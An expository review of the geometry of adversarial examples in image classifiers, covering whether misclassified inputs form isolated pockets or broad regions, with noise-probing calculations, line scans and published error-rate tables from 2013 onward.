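# Are adversarial examples isolated points or broad regions? The empirical tests of 2014 to 2017

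## What was claimed about adversarial examples, and what would test it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. In the standard illustration, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a researcher adds a pattern too faint for people to see, the network labels it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named such inputs adversarial examples.

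Their finding left open what surrounds an adversarial example. It could be an isolated point with correctly labelled images on every side, or it could sit well inside a large region of images that the network mislabels. The 2013 paper tended to favour the first view and compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are found everywhere among the real numbers but have a total length of zero. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for broad regions in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, although two of the three had also co-written the earlier paper. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers tested the two views by moving images along fixed directions, adding random noise to images that already fooled a network, and counting the independent directions in which a single image could be changed to make the network mislabel it. The answer matters in practice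 because, if adversarial examples were isolated, a small random change would make the network label most of them correctly.

### Images as points, classifiers as maps

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, which give 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. These values are the coordinates of a point in a 784-dimensional space. Similar images are nearby points, and changing an image moves its point.

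A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to every point in this space, dividing it into one region for each label. A region may consist of several separate pieces. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. A neural network defines this boundary indirectly, by computing a score for each label and choosing the highest, so the boundary lies where the two highest scores are equal.

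Calling an image "slightly altered" requires a measure of how much it has changed. The perturbation, δ, is the vector of pixel changes. Its L2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its max norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε give the same max norm, though a viewer would hardly judge the two changes equal. The second perturbation's L2 norm is √n times as large, where n is the number of pixel values. For MNIST, that factor is 28.

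*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, gives the definition that is now usual. For an image x with true label y, an adversarial example at radius ε is a point x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. A claim that adversarial examples are rare or common therefore means little until the norm and radius are fixed. The same work defines a local robust radius, the distance from x to the nearest point with a different label. For a two-class linear classifier that labels by the sign of w·x + b, the L2 radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the flat decision boundary.

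Researchers find adversarial examples by using the network's own error signal. Training a network means lowering a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with parameters θ does badly on image x with true label y. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the gradient into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

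η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation. Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. If no pixel may move by more than ε, using the sign of the gradient makes this sum as large as possible, because every pixel moves the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With n pixel values and an average gradient magnitude of m, the loss rises by about εmn. This total can be large even though each pixel contributes very little, because n is in the hundreds or thousands.

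In the 2013 attack, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation, in L2 norm, that would give the image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they used a numerical optimiser that balanced the length of the perturbation against the loss. Such a search tends to stop just across the nearest stretch of the decision boundary, whereas FGSM takes a step of fixed size and may land far beyond it. On MNIST, the 2013 search needed an average change of about 0.06 per pixel on two small networks, an L2 length of roughly 1.7. An FGSM step with ε = 0.25, the value Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same digits, can have an L2 length of 7. Experiments that use different attacks may therefore test rather different parts of the input space.

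### The pocket hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues' two small digit networks mislabelled only about 1.6% of unseen test images, yet their search found an adversarial example very close to every image they tried. Tanay and Griffin later named this the adversarial examples paradox, in which the classes seem well separated but also seem to intersect everywhere.

The 2013 paper first describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. Its closing discussion describes the set of adversarial inputs as having extremely low probability, so that test sets rarely or never contain one, but also as dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test image.

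An earlier version of the paper introduces the comparison with the words "The explanation is". The final version, of February 2014, calls it a possible explanation and adds that the authors did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur. They ran no experiment designed to measure the shape of a pocket. Later writers treated the suggestion as a full theory, but it is called the pocket hypothesis below because it was offered tentatively.

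The comparison rests on two properties of the rational numbers that seem hard to reconcile. They are dense, meaning that every interval, however short, contains one, and yet they have total length zero. The second property holds because the rationals are countable, so they can be listed in a sequence and covered, one by one, with intervals of length c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on. Together these intervals cover a total length of at most c, and c can be as small as we like. A real number drawn at random from an interval is therefore irrational with probability one, even though there are rationals arbitrarily close to it.

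Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into an explicit classifier whose task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. It scores perfectly on randomly drawn real numbers, because practically none of them are rational. But an adversary can make it fail by changing any of those numbers very slightly, because every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

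The example proves that perfect test accuracy and universal vulnerability can coexist, but it does not make it likely that they coexist for this reason in a neural network. Tanay and Griffin asked how training would produce such an odd rule, and found no detailed answer in the 2013 paper beyond an appeal to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University had touched on the same gap in November 2014. According to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi posted in 2019, one participant observed that a classifier could err on a dense subset without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed, and wished good luck to anyone trying to prove that "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs" exists.

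### Why the comparison cannot hold literally

The claim that adversarial examples are isolated points is false for an ordinary neural network. The argument needs only that the network's scores change continuously with the image, without jumps, and they do. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, notes that the usual building blocks (convolutions, fully connected layers, rectified linear units, max pooling) are all continuous, even where they have corners. The 2013 paper describes networks as "fairly discontinuous", but it uses the word loosely to mean steep change, and its formal section assumes a continuous loss.

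Suppose that at an adversarial image x′, the wrong label's score exceeds the next highest score by m > 0. Because the scores are continuous, every score changes by less than m/2 within some distance r of x′. Changes that small can't close a gap of m, so the wrong label still has the highest score throughout the ball of radius r around x′. In the space of real-valued images, an error with a strict lead is therefore never an isolated point, and the set of such errors has nonzero volume.

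The same reasoning applies to the clean image. If the correct label wins there with a strict lead, some ball around the image contains no errors, so the errors are not dense near it. This rules out a version of the analogy in which errors resemble the intervals that covered the rationals earlier. Positive volume alone would not rule it out, because when c is small those intervals form a set that has small but positive volume and is still dense.

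The argument applies to every point except ties, which lie on the decision boundary. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) states the usual assumption that a classifier is continuous almost everywhere, so the chance of drawing a point exactly on its boundary is zero. The rational-number classifier violates this assumption because its label changes within every interval, however short, which makes it continuous nowhere.

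Continuity settles only part of the question, however, because it gives no useful size for the ball. A size can be computed from the 2013 paper, in which Szegedy and colleagues listed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, can stretch a distance: 20 for the first layer, 10 for the second, then 7, 7.3, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of about 5.6 million for the whole network. If an adversarial image's wrong label leads by 10 points, the guaranteed ball has a radius of 10/(2 × 5.6 million), a little under one millionth. That is far less than one grey level in one pixel of an ordinary 8-bit image, so a stored image could be the only storable image in its ball. The true ball may be vastly larger, because no actual image produces the worst case at every layer. Shalizi similarly objected that these bounds are a global property,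 while the puzzle is a local one.

Only the literal reading of "pockets" remains from the 2013 suggestion. On this reading, adversarial examples occupy many small regions, each narrow compared with its distance from the clean image. Together these regions hold very little probability, yet almost every image has at least one close to it. Only measuring the size of the regions can show whether this is true.

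The fact that adversarial examples lie close to almost every image is weak evidence that they form small pockets, because in a space of many dimensions a large, solid region can be close to nearly every point without being a dense set scattered among them. Dube worked out the case of a class that fills a ball in n dimensions. The share of the ball's volume lying within a fraction α of the radius from its surface is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With n = 784 and α = 0.01 that share is 99.96%, so nearly every point of the class is close to the outside, which is one solid region. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, but the effect does not depend on that shape. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for images in a cube. If the classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube's volume, and the images that truly belong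 to that class are not packed beyond a fixed density, then the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby approaches one as the dimension grows. Natural images cluster tightly, so the density condition limits how far the theorem applies to them.

### The rival prediction

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples "occur in broad subspaces". Their reasoning starts from the approximation behind FGSM. If the loss responds almost linearly to changes in the image, a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises the loss enough, and for that it needs a positive dot product with the gradient and sufficient length. Its exact position hardly matters. In the purely linear case the successful perturbations fill everything on the far side of a flat surface, a half-space that extends without limit and has as many dimensions as the image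 has pixel values. ("Subspace" is a loose term for this, but the literature has kept it.)

Another argument for broad regions came from transfer, the fact that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. If errors occurred only at very precise locations, two networks trained separately should seldom err at the same ones, and they would have little reason to agree on the wrong label. Broad regions in roughly the same direction from the original image would explain the overlap. The argument has some force, but it is indirect because it infers the shape of each model's error region from the behaviour of several models.

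Small random noise should rarely turn a clean image into an adversarial example, whether adversarial examples are isolated points or fill broad regions. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image along the gradient. In a direction at angle θ to the gradient, the distance to the boundary is d/cos θ. When the number of dimensions n is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and the typical size of cos θ is about 1/√n. For an MNIST image, half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and the typical distance along the rest is about 28 times d. Small random noise will therefore rarely reach even a half-space, which is as broad as a region can be.

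The debate has also confused the space near clean images with the input space as a whole. In a popular article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow listed the belief that adversarial examples occur in small pockets as a myth, and replied that most arbitrary points in space are misclassified. One network had labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses. But the pocket hypothesis concerns the surroundings of clean images, and those noise images have no clean image near them. Errors can be common across the whole space even if they are very rare close to a photograph.

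### Five properties, five kinds of test

"Isolated" and "broad" each combine several properties that can occur separately. A region can extend far in some directions but be so thin in others that a small random step leaves it, as with a sheet of paper. It can also be thin everywhere yet connected, or consist of thick pieces that don't connect. Many more combinations are possible in 784 dimensions, where a region might extend far in forty independent directions and be very thin in the other 744.

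The table pairs each property with the experiment that measures it. Noise probing means adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the label stays the same. A line scan records the network's output as the image moves along one fixed direction. GAAS (Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace), a 2017 method, constructs many mutually perpendicular directions, each partly aligned with the loss gradient.

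| Property | Test | Result that counts against pockets | Result that counts against broad regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rarely chance finds errors | Noise probing around a clean image | Weak noise often changes the label | Errors are much rarer than a flat boundary at the same distance would produce |
| Extent along a line | Line scan through an adversarial image | The wrong label holds over one long, unbroken stretch | The correct label soon returns, or labels alternate in short bursts |
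| Thickness in random directions | Noise probing around an adversarial image | The wrong label survives noise as long as the original perturbation | Much weaker noise restores the correct label |
| Number of dimensions | A count of perpendicular adversarial directions at one image, for instance with GAAS | Many directions work | One or very few work |
| Connectedness | A search for paths between misclassified images that never leave the error region | Paths join most pairs | Thorough searches find no paths |

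Both sides expect a low error rate, so the rarity test has to compare the measured rate with a flat-boundary calculation. This calculation treats the boundary near the image as flat and predicts how many errors a given amount of noise should cause. Fewer errors than predicted would mean that the error region is smaller than the half-space it would fill if the boundary were flat.

A line scan takes the least computation of these experiments, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to argue against the view that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers. It can refute the claim that errors are isolated points along the chosen line, but it can't show whether the region of errors is narrow or broad in other directions. It tests only one direction out of hundreds, the one the attack was designed to exploit.

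The result of the thickness test depends heavily on how the adversarial image was made. If an optimiser leaves the image exactly on a flat boundary, random noise pushes it back to the correct side about half of the time, even though the region beyond the boundary is as thick as a region can be. An adversarial image that noise easily corrects may therefore lie in a thin region or just inside a deep one, and the experimenter has to move further past the boundary to distinguish the two.

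Counting the perpendicular directions that cause errors is a better guide to breadth than testing along any one line. But even with a count of forty, we don't know whether mixtures of those directions also cause errors. They do if the boundary is flat and the perturbations stay on its far side, but if the boundary is curved, researchers have to test the mixtures.

Connectedness is the hardest property to disprove. Finding a path between two misclassified images that stays inside the error region proves that both belong to the same piece of it, but a search may fail only because the path bends in a way it did not try. Connectedness is also the property least relevant to the original dispute, since a few enormous regions with no path between them would be disconnected but would look nothing like pockets.

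## How rarely does random noise around a clean image find an error?

According to the pocket hypothesis, adversarial examples are so rare that random noise will almost never produce one. Szegedy and colleagues checked this in 2013. As a control for the attacks on their MNIST classifiers, they added Gaussian noise to the images, drawn independently for each pixel with mean zero and standard deviation s. They measured both attacks and noise by the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST is the L2 norm of the change divided by 28.

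One of their networks, FC100-100-10, has two hidden layers of 100 units and labels all its training images correctly. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it mislabel all of them. Noise with s = 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with s = 0.3, five times as large, caused 5%. A wider network, with 200 units in each hidden layer, had error rates of 0% and 4.3% at the same noise levels. One of the linear classifiers made slightly fewer errors under weak noise (5.0%) than on clean training images (6.7%). Noise seldom improves a classifier, so the noise figures probably come from a sample of the images, and a difference of a point or two means little.

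The group also tried noise on test images, using three networks each trained on half of the training data. These networks mislabelled 2.0% to 2.1% of the clean images, 2.2% to 2.6% with noise at s = 0.06, about the size of the attacks on them, and 2.6% to 2.8% with noise at s = 0.1. A figure in the paper shows digits under noise with s = 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read these digits, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

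### What a flat boundary predicts

These results look like strong support for pockets, but small random noise rarely reaches even a half-space. The flat-boundary calculation shows how rarely. Let m be the distance from an image to the flat boundary, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. A noise vector z carries the image across only if its component in that direction, u·z, exceeds m. This component is the sum of uᵢzᵢ over all pixels. Each zᵢ is normal with variance s², so the sum is normal with variance s²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals s² because u has length 1. The chance of crossing is therefore

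P(error) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The number of pixels, n, determines how far the noise moves the image in total, though it does not appear in this formula. The squared length of z is a sum of n squared pixel changes that average s² each, so the length is close to s√n. On MNIST, noise moves an image by about 28s overall but typically only by about s toward or away from the boundary. Nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary, so it does not bring the image closer to an error.

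For FC100-100-10, the average distance to the boundary is m = 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6. The table compares the error rates predicted for a flat boundary at that distance with the observed rates. The last row is only a rough comparison, because the figure with s = 1 has no model name.

| Noise per pixel (s) | Length of the noise | m/s | Predicted errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 16 | About 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0% |
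| 0.3 | 8.4 | 5.4 | About 3 in 100 million | 5% |
| 1 | 28 | 1.6 | 5% | 49% |

At s = 0.1 the prediction is practically zero, so finding no errors there is not evidence for pockets. A few samples of weak noise would miss even a half-space. Some recent work still infers that the region is tiny because noise finds nothing. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) includes a very small adversarial volume in its definition of an attack, on the grounds that a few samples of random noise would otherwise find an error.

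### Why strong noise causes more errors than predicted

At s = 0.3 the network made over a million times as many errors as the flat-boundary calculation predicts. The formula would give 5% only if the boundary were about 0.49 away instead of 1.6.

Part of the gap comes from the measured distance, which is probably too large. The 2013 attack targeted a chosen wrong label, which need not be the nearest one, and its optimiser found only approximate solutions. It also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, so the attack could move each of them in only one direction, whereas Gaussian noise can push them outside the range. If this limit blocks half of the squared gradient, the perturbation must be √2 times as long as it would be without the limit. Correcting for that would bring m down to 1.15 and raise the predicted error rate at s = 0.3 by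 a factor of 2,000, to about 6 in 100,000, which is still far below 5%.

Images also differ in their distance from the boundary, and the average error rate depends mostly on the closest images. If 31% of the images were only 0.3 from the boundary and the rest about 2.2, the mean would still be 1.6, and the formula would give 5% errors at s = 0.3 and practically none at s = 0.1. A smaller group even closer to the boundary would not fit the data. At a distance of 0.1, it would have to contain 14% of the images to produce the same 5%, and it would then have caused about 2% errors at s = 0.1, where the network made none. Some test images must be much closer than average, because noise with s = 0.06 caused a few extra errors even though an image at the average distance is 28 standard deviations from the boundary at that strength.

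An MNIST image has nine wrong labels, and each can have its own boundary. Nine flat boundaries at the same distance would multiply the predicted rate by at most nine, so it would still be only roughly 3 in 10 million.

Curvature could have a much larger effect. At a sideways distance r, a surface with curvature κ departs from a flat one by about ½κr². Noise with s = 0.3 moves an image about 8.4 sideways, so even a slight bend toward the image brings the boundary much closer. An average curvature of 0.032 across all directions would reduce the effective distance from 1.6 to 0.49, which would account for the 5%. The radius of curvature would then be 31, more than the longest diagonal of the MNIST input space (28). At s = 0.1, the same bend would bring the boundary only 0.13 closer, so there would still be no errors. But at s = 1, it would make nearly every noisy image an error. If the 51% figure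 comes from a similar network, the boundary can't keep bending this way that far out.

Direct measurements of curvature give this explanation little support. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature around CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image, which makes noise errors rarer. Small digit-recognition networks from 2013 may differ, but the gap seems more likely to come from an overestimated distance and a wide spread between images.

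The gap is not evidence for pockets, which would make errors rarer than a flat boundary does. It also doesn't prove that there are broad regions around the adversarial examples. Noise of length 8.4 moves the image much farther than an attack of length 1.6, so the errors it finds could belong to other regions.

### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the calculation in reverse. They measured how often noise fools a network and asked how close the nearest error should then be. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, a flat boundary must lie at distance

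m = −s Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In their worked example, 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are errors at s = 0.1. The formula then puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Errors don't have to be extraordinarily rare in noise for one of them to lie very close to the clean image.

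To see whether real networks follow the formula, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a fixed distance of the image. They repeated this for several models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest departure came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicted from its errors in noise. The 2013 digit network's nearest errors are also farther away than the formula predicts. PGD can miss the nearest error, so these distances are upper bounds. The search also stopped at a distance of 1.

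One CIFAR-10 image in the paper provides more direct evidence about where the noise errors lie. At s = 0.05, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of the image's noisy copies. A flat boundary would produce that error rate if it were 0.11 away, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged a large number of the noise errors. Each was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancels the directions in which the noise vectors differ and keeps what they share. If the errors had been in pockets scattered in unrelated directions, they would have shared nothing, and the network should have labelled the average correctly. This result is for a single image, but the test takes little compute and would be easy to repeat on thousands.

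Ford and colleagues also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not assume a flat boundary. It bounds the median distance from noisy copies of an image to the nearest error, whereas the earlier formula starts from the clean image. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, this median is at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. A half-space reaches that maximum, while finely scattered pockets with the same total probability would be much closer to most of the noisy copies. The group drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and found median distances close to the maximum in all five models they tested.

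This is the strongest evidence from noise tests against finely scattered pockets but, as with the other distance measurements, the measured distance is too large whenever PGD misses a closer error. This makes the error region look more like a half-space than it is.

Some cases in the same paper fit the flat-boundary picture less well. With noise of s = 0.08, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of copies of a panda photograph as miniature poodles. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the model labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the model would label 38% of the noisy copies as indris. Unless it does, the indri region must be much narrower than a half-space.

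An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples departs from the formula even more clearly. It withstands small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but noise with s = 0.3 reduces its accuracy from 98.4% to 78.2%, while the ordinary network drops from 99.2% to 96.9%. Ford and colleagues' explanation is that the network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, so small changes have no effect. If the threshold is halfway, though, noise with s = 0.3 pushes about 5% of fully black or white pixels across it, or nearly 40 pixels per image. A network can therefore make many errors in noise even when its adversarial examples are distant.

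### Measurements on current models

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) define probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random perturbation around a clean image leaves the classifier's label correct. They credit the concept to Webb and colleagues (2018).

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 229 models on seven datasets keep the correct label under random noise. It drew 100 random perturbations for each test image that the model labelled correctly. In the main test, each pixel value moves by a random amount, with all amounts up to a fixed radius equally likely. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) kept the correct label for 97.6% of the perturbations at a radius of 0.03. Its accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Five vision transformers,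 a newer type of network, kept the correct label for 98.2% to 99.3% of the perturbations and also scored 0% under attack. The contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found on small digit networks therefore persists in much larger and more accurate models.

The ResNet-18 errors were concentrated in a minority of images. About 90% of the images kept their label in at least 99% of the draws. Those images contributed less than one percentage point of the 2.4% overall error rate, so the remaining tenth must have been misclassified in at least 14% of draws on average. The digit results seemed to imply a similarly wide spread in distances.

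At larger radii the flat-boundary calculation fails for this network. Noise is as likely to move an image away from a single flat boundary as toward it, so it can cause errors in at most half of draws. The ResNet-18 changed its label in 53% of draws at a radius of 0.12, so several boundaries or curvature must contribute. The largest transformer changed its label in only 12% of draws at the same radius, so resistance to noise varies widely among networks that all fail completely under attack.

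Training on noise makes noise errors rarer but doesn't remove the nearby adversarial examples. In the same benchmark, it reduced the ResNet-18's errors at a radius of 0.03 from 2.4% to 0.9%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar result in 2014 with a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. After training with random changes of ±ε to every pixel, the network still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without such training. Training on PGD examples reduced the ResNet-18's noise errors to 0.4% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 46%.

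The flat-boundary formula explains why training on noise does so little against attacks. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.018. Once the boundary is 0.09 away, or five standard deviations, an attacker can still reach it by moving the image only that far, but noise crosses it about three times in ten million draws, so training on noise has almost no errors left to correct.

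Sampling can't directly test the claim that errors have "extremely low probability" around an image. If 100 draws produce no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ford and colleagues calculated that the nearest error can be as far away as 5 only if noise with s = 0.6 causes fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ draws. Researchers have to estimate rates this low from a model of the boundary, such as the flat one, or with methods that steer the sampling toward errors.

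### Noise with no image underneath

All these error rates depend on where the samples come from. Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers trained on MNIST on 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise with s = 1 and no digit underneath. They called these "rubbish class" examples because none of the ten labels is right, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any label a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made an error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network made an error on 93.4% of 1,000 samples. The group concluded that these models give sensible outputs only in a very thin region around the training data, and make errors in most of the input space.

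The noise in the 2013 figure was equally strong but was added to images of digits, and a classifier labeled 51% of them correctly. Errors can thus be almost absent close to an image, common farther away, and nearly universal where there is no image.

The pure-noise result also depends on what counts as an error. The maxout network's last layer, a softmax, makes the ten label probabilities add up to one, so they can't all be near zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax with ten independent outputs, the error rate fell to 68%. A linear classifier made errors on 59.8% of the samples. A radial basis function network, which produces confident predictions only near learned reference points, made none.

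The samples are not possible images either. A normal variable with s = 1 falls between 0 and 1 only 34% of the time, so about two thirds of the pixel values in each sample lie outside the valid range. Linear models give more extreme outputs as inputs move away from the data, so high confidence on these samples is expected.

The errors were spread very unevenly across the labels. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST errors as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled as frogs, and five of the ten classes never appeared. These counts would fit a few enormous regions far from the data better than a fine mixture of all labels, but they can't show whether the inputs with one label form a single region.

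Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on pure noise and was just as accurate on clean digits. A single gradient-sign step from a noise sample could still fool it.

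## What do scans along the gradient-sign direction show?

Random noise almost always moves an image alongside the decision boundary, whereas a line scan follows one chosen direction and records where the label changes and whether it changes back. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues ran a very short scan of this kind, with two points per image, to study transfer rather than the shape of error regions. They took perturbations that fooled one MNIST network, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel, and lengthened them to 0.1 in the same direction. Each image's L2 distance from the clean original rose from about 1.7 to 2.8.

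The attacked network mislabelled all of the images at both lengths. The optimiser that produced the shorter perturbations tends to stop just past the boundary. If it had stopped inside thin pockets surrounded by correctly labelled points, the extra distance of 1.1 should have returned most of the images to the correct label. If correctly labelled points had made up even a tenth of the line at that distance, about a tenth of the images would have regained the correct label.

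The longer perturbations also caused many more errors on networks that were not used to make them. Errors rose from 26.2% to 98% on another network trained on the same half of the data, and from 5.9% to 43% on a network trained on the other half. Gaussian noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. The other network trained on the same half must have classified at least 72% of the images correctly at the shorter length and wrongly at the longer one. That would happen if its decision boundary lay a little beyond the attacked network's.

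Testing only two points per line would miss any stretch of correct labels between them. The error rates also don't distinguish between wrong labels, so the two points for an image could lie in different error regions.

### The 2014 scan

Goodfellow and colleagues filled in the line a year later, for a single image. They took an MNIST image of a 4 and a maxout network with ordinary training, and used the sign of the loss gradient as a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. They then added ε times this pattern to the image for many values of ε, both positive and negative. At each value they recorded the network's ten class scores z₁ to z₁₀, which the softmax layer turns into probabilities:

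pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The scores show more detail than the probabilities. Once one score is at least 10 higher than all the others, its probability is above 99.9%, and widening the gap further barely changes it.

The ten scores, plotted against ε, formed lines made of visibly straight pieces. The label 4 scored highest only near the clean image. When ε was large enough in the direction that raises the loss, the network gave wrong labels that stayed stable over a wide range of ε. Further out, the scores became extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fill contiguous regions along the gradient-sign direction and do not occur in "fine pockets".

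The straight pieces are expected, because the output of a maxout unit is piecewise linear along any line, and so are the scores of a network built from such units. The plot also shows that the segments are long enough to see, but counting them requires other methods.

A scan made of long straight segments can contain few separate pockets of error. On a stretch of the line where all ten scores are linear, label i has the top score wherever zᵢ is at least as large as each of the other nine. Two straight lines cross at most once, so each of these nine comparisons holds on a single interval, and so do all nine together. A label that loses the top score therefore can't regain it until some score bends. If the scan consists of K such stretches, it contains at most 10K intervals of constant label. Errors mixed among correct labels as finely as the rationals among the reals would need infinitely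 many bends.

### The linear case in numbers

With no bends at all, an error that has begun never ends. Consider images of four pixels and a classifier with two labels, A and B, which chooses A when the score

g(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 2

is positive. The image (0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) truly belongs to A, and its score is 0.8. An FGSM step lowers the first and third pixels by ε and raises the other two by ε. Each unit of ε then lowers the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7, so along the scan the score is 0.8 − 7ε. The probability of A in the table is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), the two-class version of softmax.

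| ε | Image | Score | Probability of A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1.9, −0.8, 1.8, −0.9) | 7.8 | 99.96% | A |
| 0 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | 69% | A |
| 0.1 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.1 | 52% | A |
| 0.2 | (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | −0.6 | 35% | B |
| 1 | (−0.1, 1.2, −0.2, 1.1) | −6.2 | 0.2% | B |
| 10 | (−9.1, 10.2, −9.2, 10.1) | −69.2 | Practically 0 | B |

The error starts at ε = 0.8/7, or about 0.11, and continues for every larger ε, with growing confidence. In general, it starts at g(x)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This persistence does not depend on the sign pattern. If an attacker lowers only the first pixel, the score falls by 1 per unit instead of 7, so the error starts at 0.8 and also continues for every larger change.

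Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier, a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25 in the gradient-sign direction. Because the model is linear, any image misclassified after that step stays misclassified at every larger step in the same direction. For a deep network, this has to be measured, and the published scan measured it for one image of a 4.

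### One step on many images

FGSM error rates extend the test to a large number of images, though they give only one point on each line. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Errors | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
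| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The step size was the same for every image, so nobody had tuned it to land inside a pocket of wrong labels. If correct and wrong labels each covered half of every line beyond the boundary, a preset step would cause errors about half the time. The ordinary maxout network's error rate was 89.4% at ε = 0.25, so it kept the correct label on only 10.6% of the lines. Some of those lines may not have reached the boundary by that point, and others may have crossed it and returned to the correct label.

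The confidence figures support the same conclusion. When the wrong label has a probability of 97.6%, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.976/0.024), or 3.7. The image is therefore not on a decision boundary, though how far it could move before the label changes depends on how steeply the scores change.

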